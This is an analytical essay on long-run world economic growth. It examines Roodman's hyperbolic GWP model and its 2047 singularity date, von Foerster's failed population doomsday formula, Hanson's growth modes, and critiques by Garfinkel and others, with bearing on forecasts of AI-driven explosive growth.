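Population accounts for about 91% of economic growth in the farming period and 87% between 1500 and 1820. When a farming economy doubled its output, most of the increase went to supporting more people at the old standard of living. After 1820, population's share drops to about 40%, and since 2000 it has been a third. These are shares of the logarithm of growth, which lets the contributions of population and output per person add up.

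This result follows partly from Roodman's assumption that early incomes were flat, but it doesn't depend much on the exact assumption. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, population's share is 91%. If income started at $250 instead of $400, and the population in 10,000 BCE was 10 million, the top of the Census Bureau's range, population's share falls to 82%.

### Running modern growth backward

One argument for the acceleration needs almost no ancient data. It starts from an income too low for people to live on, which Pritchett puts at $250 a year in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices. He defends this figure in three ways.

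The first reason is that nobody has observed a society living below $250 for long. The lowest five-year average Pritchett found was $275, in Ethiopia in 1961–65. Uganda fell to $220 in 1981, but only for a single year in the middle of a civil war. The second is that people at $250 would get around 1,600 calories a day, while working productively takes 2,000 or more. Countries have rarely recorded intakes below 1,600 except during famines and other disasters. The third is that too many children would have died. From the historical link between income and mortality, Pritchett predicts that about 765 of every 1,000 children would have died young at that income in 1870, and a population can't sustain itself if the number is above 600.

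American income per person was $2,063 in 1870 and grew by about 1.7% a year afterwards. If it had also grown at 1.7% before 1870, it would have been $634 in 1800, $250 in about 1745, $117 in 1700 and $4 in 1500. The last two are too low to live on, so growth before 1870 must have been much slower most of the time. The United States did not exist in 1500, but the same calculation applies to the ancestors of any population that reached the same income.

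The exact floor makes little difference. Halving it to $125 moves the date at which incomes reach it from 1745 to about 1704. The floor also limits how fast income could have grown. Britain was richer than the United States in 1870, with an income of $2,740. Even if Britons had been at the $250 floor in 1 CE, their income could have grown by an average of only 0.13% a year from then until 1870.

Pritchett used the floor to show that rich and poor countries had grown further apart since 1870, and he credits the economist Simon Kuznets with the point about acceleration. Benjamin Jones applies that point to Davidson's report in his review, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. Jones finds 30% growth very unlikely, but he calls Pritchett's argument "quite definitive" on the existence of a large past acceleration. He thinks it doesn't matter for that argument whether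 growth rose gradually over millennia or jumped in the nineteenth century.

The floor limits income per person, but the forecasts concern total output, so population needs a similar check. The world had 7.6 billion people in 2019 and was adding about 1% a year. If population had always grown at that rate, there would have been only two people in about 200 BCE. Population growth must therefore also have been far slower in the past, even if McEvedy and Jones's estimates are wrong.

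Pritchett suspects that scholars arrived at many of their estimates of incomes in the distant past by this kind of reasoning. If so, the flat early incomes in Roodman's series and the floor argument count as only one piece of evidence.

Some historians dislike the picture of unchanging poverty that economists draw from such arguments. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian, disputes the claim that income per person did not grow before 1800 or 1900, and argues that there is quite a bit of evidence against De Long's assumptions in particular. The floor argument allows for some growth. Incomes could have doubled over two centuries, which takes only 0.35% growth a year, and then halved again, and this could have happened many times. But they could not have kept rising at anything like the modern rate.

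### Long averages and short stretches

The poor data distort averages over very long periods much less than the details within them. Growth is far faster now than in antiquity on any of the available estimates. Those that imply the fastest ancient growth put the population at 1 million in 10,000 BCE and 400 million in 1 CE, an increase of 0.06% a year. Even on the very generous assumption that income per person quadrupled over those ten thousand years, total output grew by only about 0.07% a year. Growth of 3% is about forty times faster.

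The intermediate rate for 1500–1820 holds up fairly well too. HYDE's error band for 1500 is about ±31%. If Roodman's population figure for that year is wrong by up to that much, growth over the next three centuries was between 0.23% and 0.43% a year instead of 0.31%. The whole range is still well above the farming average and well below the nineteenth century's rate.

How the population grew within the farming period is mostly guesswork. The Census Bureau's ranges allow anything from a halving to a twentyfold increase between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Roodman's figures imply a doubling time of about 15,000 years for that period, but the common rough figure of 3,000 years fits the evidence equally well. Growth in the first fifteen centuries CE is nearly as uncertain. If there were 170 million people in 1 CE, the population grew to about two and a half times that size by 1500, but if there were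 400 million, it grew by less than a tenth.

Estimates of world output in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, depend heavily on assumptions about income. Output falls by 4% between 1300 and 1400 in Roodman's series and rises by 40% in De Long's, even without the adjustment for new goods. De Long infers higher incomes from the fast population growth after 1400, while Roodman assumes that income fell along with population. French records suggest that Roodman's assumption is wrong for this period, at least in France, where income per person rose by about a quarter over the century. Roodman notes that his method may miss such effects.

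So these figures can't show whether growth rose gradually through the farming era or stayed low and then jumped. People who fit curves to them are partly fitting guesses.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain when expressed as a ratio. Davidson argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise to 30% had some precedent. Jones objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on the ancient rate one chooses. If that rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, which would make any future growth rate look possible. He thinks the record firmly supports only an increase of about three percentage points, and 30% growth would need another twenty-seven.

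Davidson accepted much of this and said he was now less inclined to rely on the ratio. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, since the largest increase on record was then about 0.3 points. To stop people picking arbitrarily low starting rates, he also suggested counting only rates that lasted for several consecutive doublings of GWP. Roodman's farming period contains about seven doublings, which is enough, but the population figures are too poor to establish whether they came at even a roughly steady rate.

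## The case for one continuous acceleration

We can't tell from the farming-era estimates whether growth rose gradually or in jumps, so anyone projecting the acceleration forward has to assume its shape. The simplest choice is a single curve, g = s·y^B, with the same s and B from the Bronze Age to the computer age. Since 1960, researchers have fitted this equation or close relatives of it, first to world population and later to GWP. They have repeatedly found B well above 0, which means that the fitted curve reaches infinity at a definite date. One of these curves is old enough to compare with what happened next.

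### Why a scale effect leads to infinity

The yearly increase in output is the growth rate multiplied by output, so the equation can also be written as:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

A change of variable makes this easy to solve. Let x = y^(−B). When B is above 0, x shrinks as the economy grows, and it is zero only if y is infinite. By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1) × s·y^(1+B) = −sB

The powers of y cancel, so x falls by the same amount every year and must eventually hit zero. If it starts at x₀, this takes x₀/(sB) years. That equals 1/(B·g₀), where g₀ is the starting growth rate, as in the formula given earlier for the time left. Turning x back into output gives

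y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

where T is the date of the singularity. If B is negative, x rises with y and can go on rising for ever, so output never becomes infinite. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and output takes for ever to reach infinity.

For a given s and B, output depends only on how many years are left before T. Halving the time left doubles output if B is 1, and multiplies it by about 3.5 if B is 0.55. So output plotted against years left is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, though we have to pick T before we can draw the graph.

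### Von Foerster's doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, worked with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted this formula:

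population in year t = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is 1/B, so B is about 1.01, and population doubles each time half the years remaining until the date of infinite population pass. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had known the formula and the population figures up to their own time.

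In 1960, with 66.87 years left, the formula gives 179/66.87^0.99, or 2.8 billion people. In 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives 26.6 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The forecast fails even at the late end of that margin, because a singularity in the middle of 2032 would require population to be growing by about 18% a year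 now, and it is growing by about 1%.

Accounts differ on when world population stopped following von Foerster's formula. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, thinks the formula held until the 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern says it held until about 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), and adds that in the 1970s and 1980s it did better than most demographers. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* gives a date around 2000. The table suggests that population fell behind soon after 1994.

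The growth rate fell below the curve much earlier than the total did. Growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7%. By the late 1970s the formula implied more than 2%, but actual growth was lower and falling. Population had started above the curve and had grown faster than the formula required for years, so the total stayed ahead for well over a decade longer. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well long after its main assumption had failed.

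Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objects to treating von Foerster's paper as a failed forecast. He thinks von Foerster was being tongue-in-cheek and expected some social or biological control to stop the growth. The paper does propose one, a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, and its title page predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for two thousand years. I find this a fair defence of von Foerster, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to extrapolate. Nobody could have told from the close fit to two thousand years of data that the growth rate would peak within a decade.

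### From population totals to growth rates

Von Foerster's group fitted population as a function of the date, using a formula that included a date when population would become infinite. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested the relation between population size and growth directly. He calculated the growth rate between each pair of successive population estimates, going back a million years, and estimated how it varied with the population at the start of the interval, using an equation with no end date. He did this to test a theory in which more people produce more ideas.

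For data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. That puts the 95% range at roughly 1.0 to 1.4, so exponential growth, with B at 0, fits the data very badly. If the population estimates are even roughly right, larger populations grew faster. But he took most of his figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, whose compilers had partly assumed an accelerating curve.

The data behind Kremer's estimate also end just before birth rates began to fall worldwide. With B at 1.22 and growth at its 1968 peak of 2.1%, the population would have become infinite after 1/(1.22 × 0.021), or 39 years, in about 2007. Roodman's later fit to population, with data up to 2019, gives a B of about half the 1.03 that Kremer found in another version of his regression, and moves the median date of infinity to 2175.

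### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer used least squares, which picks the values of s and B that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the equation and the data. This method treats each gap as a separate chance event whose effect ends with its own interval. But in an accelerating economy, a chance event changes the economy's size, which affects all later growth.

In the earlier example, B is 1, growth starts at 0.5% and the economy would become infinite after 200 years. With no shocks, it is four times its original size after 150 years. If a lucky discovery makes it 10% larger at the outset, it is 6.3 times the original size by then, or 57% larger than without the shock. If a plague makes it 10% smaller at the outset, it is only 2.8 times the original size, or 31% smaller than without the shock. The effects of both shocks grow several-fold, especially those of the discovery. Kremer's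 use of least squares doesn't account for this. Roodman shows that it is also inconsistent, because an equation of Kremer's kind for five-year intervals implies a different equation for ten-year intervals, yet the method applies the same one to both. This is a problem because the gaps in the historical record range from nine years to 5,000.

Roodman wrote his alternative in 2020 and posted the paper on arXiv, a server for preprints, in May 2026. He calls it an "outside view", meaning that it forecasts from how growth has changed in the past and ignores the particulars of the present. His equation lets chance act at every moment:

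dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is the scale effect. The second, δ, is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the loss from tools wearing out or people forgetting skills. In the last term, dW is a tiny random step, up or down with equal chance, and σ sets the size of these steps. For any values of the four parameters, the equation gives a probability distribution for GWP in 1600 given GWP in 1500, and for every other pair of neighbouring dates, however far apart. Roodman chose the values that make the historical record most probable. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

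He simulated many histories with a known B and used both methods to estimate it from each. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for the new method, and were slightly too high on average. He grants that this test was bound to favour his method, because he used his own model to generate the histories.

Another weakness is that the random term's form makes percentage shocks get larger as the economy grows. At a B of 0.55, an economy a hundred times larger has percentage shocks 3.5 times as large. Roodman chose this form because the same substitution as before, X = Y^(−B), then produces an equation that finance researchers had already solved for interest rates. He acknowledges that this restriction on the shocks may distort the model's estimate of how random history has been.

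### An end date of 2047

For GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and some still haven't by 5000 CE. If the simulations start from actual GWP in 2019, there is much less time for luck to matter, and the median date of infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years.

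With this B and no shocks, each doubling would take 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, then 8.9, 6.1, 4.1 and so on. All the remaining doublings would take about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. Annual growth would pass 30% about six years earlier.

Roodman's date is 13 years earlier because his model starts from the size of the economy and estimates, from the whole record, how fast an economy of that size should grow. The calculation that ends in 2060 starts from the economy's actual growth rate. A shock-free path to infinity in 2047 needs growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019. Actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000, so the economy was growing at little more than half the required rate when Roodman made the forecast.

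The date doesn't depend much on the errors he tested for. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. His other choices of data put the median between 2041 and 2060. But these tests shift all the figures in the same direction, so they can't detect whether the atlas's compilers smoothed the curve.

The date is much more sensitive to when the data end. When Roodman ended his series in 2000 to compare it with De Long's, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, so the predicted infinity was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

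### One chance in 10^69

Under the fitted model, the probability that gross world product never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10^−69. For comparison, Roodman mentions an estimate that the universe contains 10^86 atoms.

The figure describes how the equation behaves once the economy is as large as it was in 2019. At that size, the scale effect is so strong compared with δ and the random shocks that practically no run of bad luck could stop the acceleration. The calculation assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, and that future shocks will resemble the past shocks estimated with the model. As Roodman notes, it leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure.

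The chance that the equation fails matters far more than the uncertainty within it. Suppose someone gives the equation a 20% chance of governing growth for the rest of the century. Their probability that output avoids the predicted explosion could then be anything up to 80%, depending on what they think happens if the equation fails. The 10^−69 makes no visible difference. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years had the same limitation, because it measured how precisely the data located the date within his formula, and the formula stopped working.

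The exponent also depends heavily on the choice of data. If the series starts in 1 million BCE and includes every year since 1950, the same probability falls to 5 × 10^−139, although the median date moves later, to 2060. In that version, humanity had a 97.8% chance in 1 million BCE of never taking off. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language probably changed how fast ideas spread, and a model with fixed parameters can't allow for that.

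Output cannot become infinite, so the question is how far the economy would follow the curve before leaving it. Whether a prediction of infinity discredits the whole model is a separate dispute.

### How well the curve fits

GWP lies close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes against the years left before 2047, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from that line. The logarithmic scale makes the fit look better than it is, because GWP doubled more than fifteen times over the series, so a point that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only about a fifteenth of the graph's height.

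In the simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This gives the model only limited support, since Roodman chose the parameters to fit that same path. A harder test is to fit the model only to the data before a given date and then find the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the next GWP figure falls. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

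Roodman ran this test for fourteen dates from 1600 to 2019. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the earlier surprises. All four figures since 1990 have been low relative to the model's predictions. Growth was therefore faster in the nineteenth century, and has been slower recently, than a single curve with random shocks would predict. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century probably broke with the past. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of the paper, doubts the single curve more generally.

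The model also depends heavily on population. When Roodman fitted it to income per person, B came out at 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, and the median simulated history reached infinite income by 6600 BCE. The model fits total output much better, but population growth accounted for about nine tenths of the growth in output before 1820. The long acceleration that the curve describes was thus mostly population growth speeding up, which has since ended. For GWP to stay on the curve, growth in income per person would have to speed up enough to make up for that, and the model doesn't describe income per person well.

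### The years since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so growth since then is a small test of the forecast. World output grew by 3.3% in 2024, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). As mentioned earlier, the IMF puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and projects 3.1% for 2026.

The table compares this with the two paths without shocks. Growth of 3.5% in each of the seven years would have made the economy 27% larger than in 2019. The pandemic made the actual rise smaller.

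| | Growth in 2026 | Output in 2026 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Path to infinity in 2047 | 8.7% | 1.69 times |
| Path to infinity in 2060 | 5.3% | 1.41 times |
| Actual (IMF projection for 2026) | 3.1% | less than 1.27 times |

Growth is well short of both paths and has not sped up. If we keep B at 0.55 but restart the calculation from 3.1% growth in 2026, the projected date of infinite output moves to around 2085, 59 years later.

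Growth may speed up again, as it did after the first millennium, but the curve is a poor guide to when. Seven years is a very short part of a twelve-thousand-year series, and growth has lagged before and then recovered. By Roodman's figures, the world economy grew by only about half between 1 CE and 1000, whereas a path to infinity in 2047 required it to grow 3.4-fold. But in 1000 there were more than a thousand years left for growth to catch up before 2047, and now there are about twenty. A slowdown that lasted even thirty more years would be short by historical standards but would continue past 2047.

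## The case for separate growth eras

Growth was faster than Roodman's single curve predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower since 1990. Both differences are easier to explain if economic history consists of a few long eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate that jumps when the next era begins. The economist Robin Hanson calls such an era a growth mode. Between 1998 and 2000 he fitted a model of this kind to estimates covering two million years, and it is still the main attempt to use the idea to make a forecast.

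### Fitting the modes

Hanson took De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones, and fitted a sum of exponential terms:

y = c₁·2^(t/d₁) + c₂·2^(t/d₂) + c₃·2^(t/d₃) + …

Each term doubles forever, with its own fixed doubling time of d years. A term with a short doubling time can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the others. Total output then grows at nearly that term's rate.

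Three terms fitted visibly badly, because the change from farming to industry took longer than a sum of two exponentials allows. A fourth term, doubling every 58 years, filled the gap, but Hanson found it hard to say what it stood for. So he also tried a more flexible way of joining the terms. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination. When a is 1, it is a plain sum. When a is large, the total nearly equals the larger of the two, so growth switches abruptly. When a is close to 0, the change takes centuries.

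| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the CES version. In it, *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes that change sharp. He thinks this is reasonable because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry, *a* is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time.

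In this version, output grew about 480-fold while hunting was the largest mode and about 190-fold while farming was. Farming grew roughly 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry roughly 150 times as fast as farming. The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 version rounds the increases in output to "a few hundred" and the differences in speed to "a hundred times".

The hunting mode is based on very little data. Hanson starts with about 10,000 people two million years ago, a figure from genetic evidence, and De Long's series has about 4 million in 10,000 BCE. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the fitted doubling time. The only figure in between is half a million for 750,000 BCE, which Roodman traced to a probable mistake. If the corrected figure of 9.65 million is right, there were more people then than at the start of farming, and there was no long era of steady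 growth.

The industrial mode has a different problem. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never come near. Hanson explains this by arguing that the change to industry is only about half complete, with industry overtaking the older mode in 2020. Much of today's non-farming economy must then count as part of the "old" mode, and he accepts that this makes it hard to read the modes literally as farming and industry.

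### From two jumps to a forecast

To forecast a fourth mode, Hanson assumes that the speed-up at each transition is a random draw from one unchanging distribution, so past speed-ups indicate how large the next might be. Besides the speed-ups to farming and industry, he gets a third by counting the evolution of animal brains as a mode before hunting. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy doubled about 160 times faster. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-millionfold in a year.

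The sum of four terms gives a much wider range, with doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The slowest, 4 years, means growth of 19% a year, which would not count as explosive here.

He estimates the date of the next transition in a similar way, from how much output grew in each earlier mode before the next one took over. The sum of four terms gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. The CES version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote, or 2072 using brain growth. Counting only the growth of the leading mode, instead of total output, gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

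The headline forecast changed between versions, mostly because the model changed. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast a possible transition within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. It put the current doubling time at 15 years, the same figure that the sum of four terms gives. By May 2000 Hanson preferred the CES version, and the forecast became a doubling time in weeks. The December 2000 abstract gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years" and describes the evidence for it as weak. The change from weeks to days is smaller than it sounds, since a doubling time of two weeks can also be given as fourteen days.

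Hanson calls his range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the doubling time "remarkably precise". The range is narrow because the three past speed-ups are similar in size, which could easily be luck with so few cases. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a normal distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval based on the two economic transitions alone runs from no speed-up to about a 40,000-fold one, which means a doubling time anywhere from seven years down to an hour and a half. Adding brain growth as a third case narrows the interval to between about four days and seven weeks. Most of the precision therefore comes from comparing economic growth with the growth of extinct animals' brains, which Hanson himself says are not directly comparable.

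He also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The model that summed four terms predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because, when fitted to the shorter record, it estimated that industry would become dominant only in about 2060. He concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

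Growth since 2000 has been slower than both versions imply. The sum of four terms implies about 4.7% a year now. The CES version implies nearly 6% in 2026, because growth at the moment of takeover is halfway between the old rate and the new one. The IMF projects 3.1%. De Long's series includes an allowance for new goods that added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800, but this explains only part of the gap.

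### A staircase as steep as the curve

Roodman later objected that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. The model is a sum of exponentials, so it calculates output from the date alone, whereas an equation like g = s·y^B calculates the growth rate from the current state of the economy. Taken literally, Roodman points out, Hanson's model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible.

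Extending the industrial term backward shows how odd this is. If industry produced about $1 trillion a year in 1903 and had always doubled every 15 years, it would have produced about one dollar a year in 1303, and the values before that would not correspond to any real production. Hanson suggests some mechanisms that would avoid this problem. A new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or a larger economy might make more attempts to find one. These are possible explanations for the pattern, but his equation includes neither.

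If the economy's size causes the jumps in growth, the growth-mode view is much closer to the single curve than it looks. In the CES fit, output grew 480-fold during the hunting era, and the growth rate then rose 240-fold. Output grew 190-fold during the farming era, and the growth rate then rose 150-fold. A smooth curve through the same points would have a B of about 0.9, steeper than Roodman's 0.55. The two models differ mainly in whether the growth rate was already rising between the jumps.

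A series of separate growth modes can even reach infinite output in finite time. If each mode lasts for about eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last, the next mode would be over in about four months and the one after it in less than a day. All the remaining modes together would take under a day more. Roodman concludes that Hanson's approach produces super-exponential growth although it is built from exponentials. Hanson himself, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), described his paper as basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. But he didn't expect an endless series of modes, because he thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades. Even a slow new mode that doubled output every two years would double it twenty times in forty years.

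### Garfinkel's single break

Hanson's forecast depends on the jumps forming a pattern. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that a single transition, which might never happen again, fits the evidence at least as well. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this rise continued an older trend.

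Garfinkel challenged the hypothesis that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. In the notation used here, that means B = 1, which is about what Kremer had found for population. Garfinkel objected mainly to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

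He therefore looked at other evidence, including archaeological datasets that he believed economists hadn't analysed before. Some use radiocarbon dates, on the theory that more people leave more remains for archaeologists to date. These series often show separate bursts of growth in different regions rather than a steady rise. He thought the best-grounded datasets conflicted at least weakly with B = 1.

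In the discussion under the post, he also reported fitting Kremer's type of equation to population data up to 1700 only. The range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but includes 0, so steady exponential growth would also fit the data for that period. He put little weight on this result because it relies on the same unreliable figures. But it shows that much of the support for a high B in the full series comes from the last three centuries.

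Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's theory that growth sped up because more people produce more ideas. Based on some reading on the history of agriculture, he thinks the theory probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. And when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data, with some methods the theory no longer predicts accelerating growth.

### What survives the criticism

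Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong number. Growth accelerates at any B above 0, so evidence against B = 1 rules out only one pace of acceleration. This is correct, but it answers only part of the criticism, because the range for the pre-1700 fit also includes 0.

Roodman also complained that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had said what kind of errors their models allow. Without that, any gap between a curve and the historical data can be put down to chance, and no data could count against the curve. A test has to specify how large the gaps should be and check that they show no pattern. If a model predicts too little output for ten dates in a row, for example, the errors aren't random. When Roodman applied this standard to his own curve, the curve failed to account for the nineteenth century. He now finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and gives significant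 weight to the possibility that all of them have already happened.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration more directly in a long reply under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the population figures between 1 CE and 1500 are too noisy to use. An error by a factor of 1.5 in the figure for 1 CE is enough to change the conclusion, and the published estimates differ by more than that. But he thought that dropping this period leaves the balance of evidence mostly unchanged, because it removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration and also one of the main pieces against it, since growth over those centuries was slower than a smooth curve predicts.

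So the argument depends on which model deserves more credit before we look at the farming era. Christiano favours the smooth curve because it is simpler. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Hanson's models had an average error of 1.7% or 1.8%, against 10% for a simple hyperbolic curve, but each has eight adjustable numbers and the curve has three. Christiano adds that the data after 1500, which are much better, fit three plain exponentials terribly. Growth climbed over more than four centuries instead of jumping from a farming rate to an industrial one. There were setbacks during the climb; for example, growth was slower between 1913 and 1950 than in the four decades before.

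Garfinkel answered that this rise could itself be the transition. A change from farming to industry that took several centuries and spread unevenly across countries need not look like the sum of two exponentials. Some of the growth after 1500 may also have had a one-time cause. After ships began to cross the Atlantic, potatoes and maize spread to Europe, Asia and Africa, which probably allowed a large increase in population.

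Another commenter found jumps easier to believe because he could tell concrete stories about what caused them, while accounts of continuous growth seemed vague to him. Christiano warned that too many such causes would make growth continuous again. If ten inventions and institutions raised growth at different times, the total would rise fairly smoothly. He made an exception for farming, because growth changes quickly once people grow more food than they find.

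I think Garfinkel is right that the record before 1500 is too poor to support a precise curve, and that this weakens premise 2 of the historical argument. But this doesn't make the single break the better model. He considers the two about equally plausible, and his case for the break relies heavily on the accounts of economic historians, who disagree with each other.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that growth could jump again even if it has come in separate modes rather than along a smooth curve, though he thinks the overall case for explosive growth would then be somewhat weaker. Nobody disputes that the industrial era is far shorter and faster than the two before it, and if a new mode could begin two centuries ago, another might begin now. He grants that there is no strong reason for the modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed, and treats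 Hanson's projection as a best guess on the assumption that they do.

Separate growth modes would weaken the historical case for explosive growth, because steady growth would be normal and each jump would need its own cause. On a smooth curve with B above 0, a growing economy normally accelerates, and steady growth needs explaining. One jump in ten thousand years shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely the next one is in any given century.

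A one-off industrial revolution could help the case for AI in another respect. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) that if the revolution was a wild departure from the earlier trend, particular new technologies can apparently change growth for the whole world. The group takes no considered view on whether it was, but in its very crude plot of output against doubling time, the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on trend.

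### Productivity in straight lines

Measurements from the last few centuries suggest a third pattern, in which even exponential growth is too fast. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. (This is Callum Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) Economists usually assume that productivity rises by a constant percentage. The paper compares that with a model in which it rises by a constant amount:

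exponential: A(t+1) = A(t) × (1 + g)

additive: A(t+1) = A(t) + b

If we set US productivity in 1947 to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 each year since. That was 2.5% growth at first. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same 0.025 was only 1.25%, and after 60 years it was 1%. On the additive model, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists is the same yearly gain measured as a percentage of a higher level of productivity.

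To test this, the paper compares the two models' ten-year forecasts of US productivity, using data from 1890 to 2022. The test started with 90% confidence in the exponential model and 10% in the additive model. Confidence in the additive model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100%. The additive model's average squared error was less than half the exponential model's. In a set of 23 countries after 1950, it had smaller ten-year errors in all but one. The paper does not claim that the additive model is exactly right, and reports that the tests could not reject a model in which productivity curves upward only slightly.

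If y stands for productivity instead of output in the equation g = s·y^B, a constant yearly gain corresponds to a B of −1, which means the growth rate is inversely proportional to productivity. People who think better technology makes the next improvement come faster would expect the opposite. The result doesn't directly contradict Roodman's estimate, because his is for total output and so includes population growth and the accumulation of machines.

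The yearly gain has changed at times, however. With US productivity in 1890 set to 1, the gain was about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and had risen to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model predicted this change. Earlier work by Philippon, which Jones and colleagues cite, finds that productivity at the technological frontier followed a roughly straight line in each of three periods, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930 and from 1930 to the present. This history also has breaks, but they are closer together and much smaller than Hanson's.

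England has unusually good early records with which to compare the break around 1650. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for how plagues changed wages by killing workers. They find essentially no growth before about 1600 and sustained growth from then on. Jones and colleagues consider this consistent with a break around 1650.

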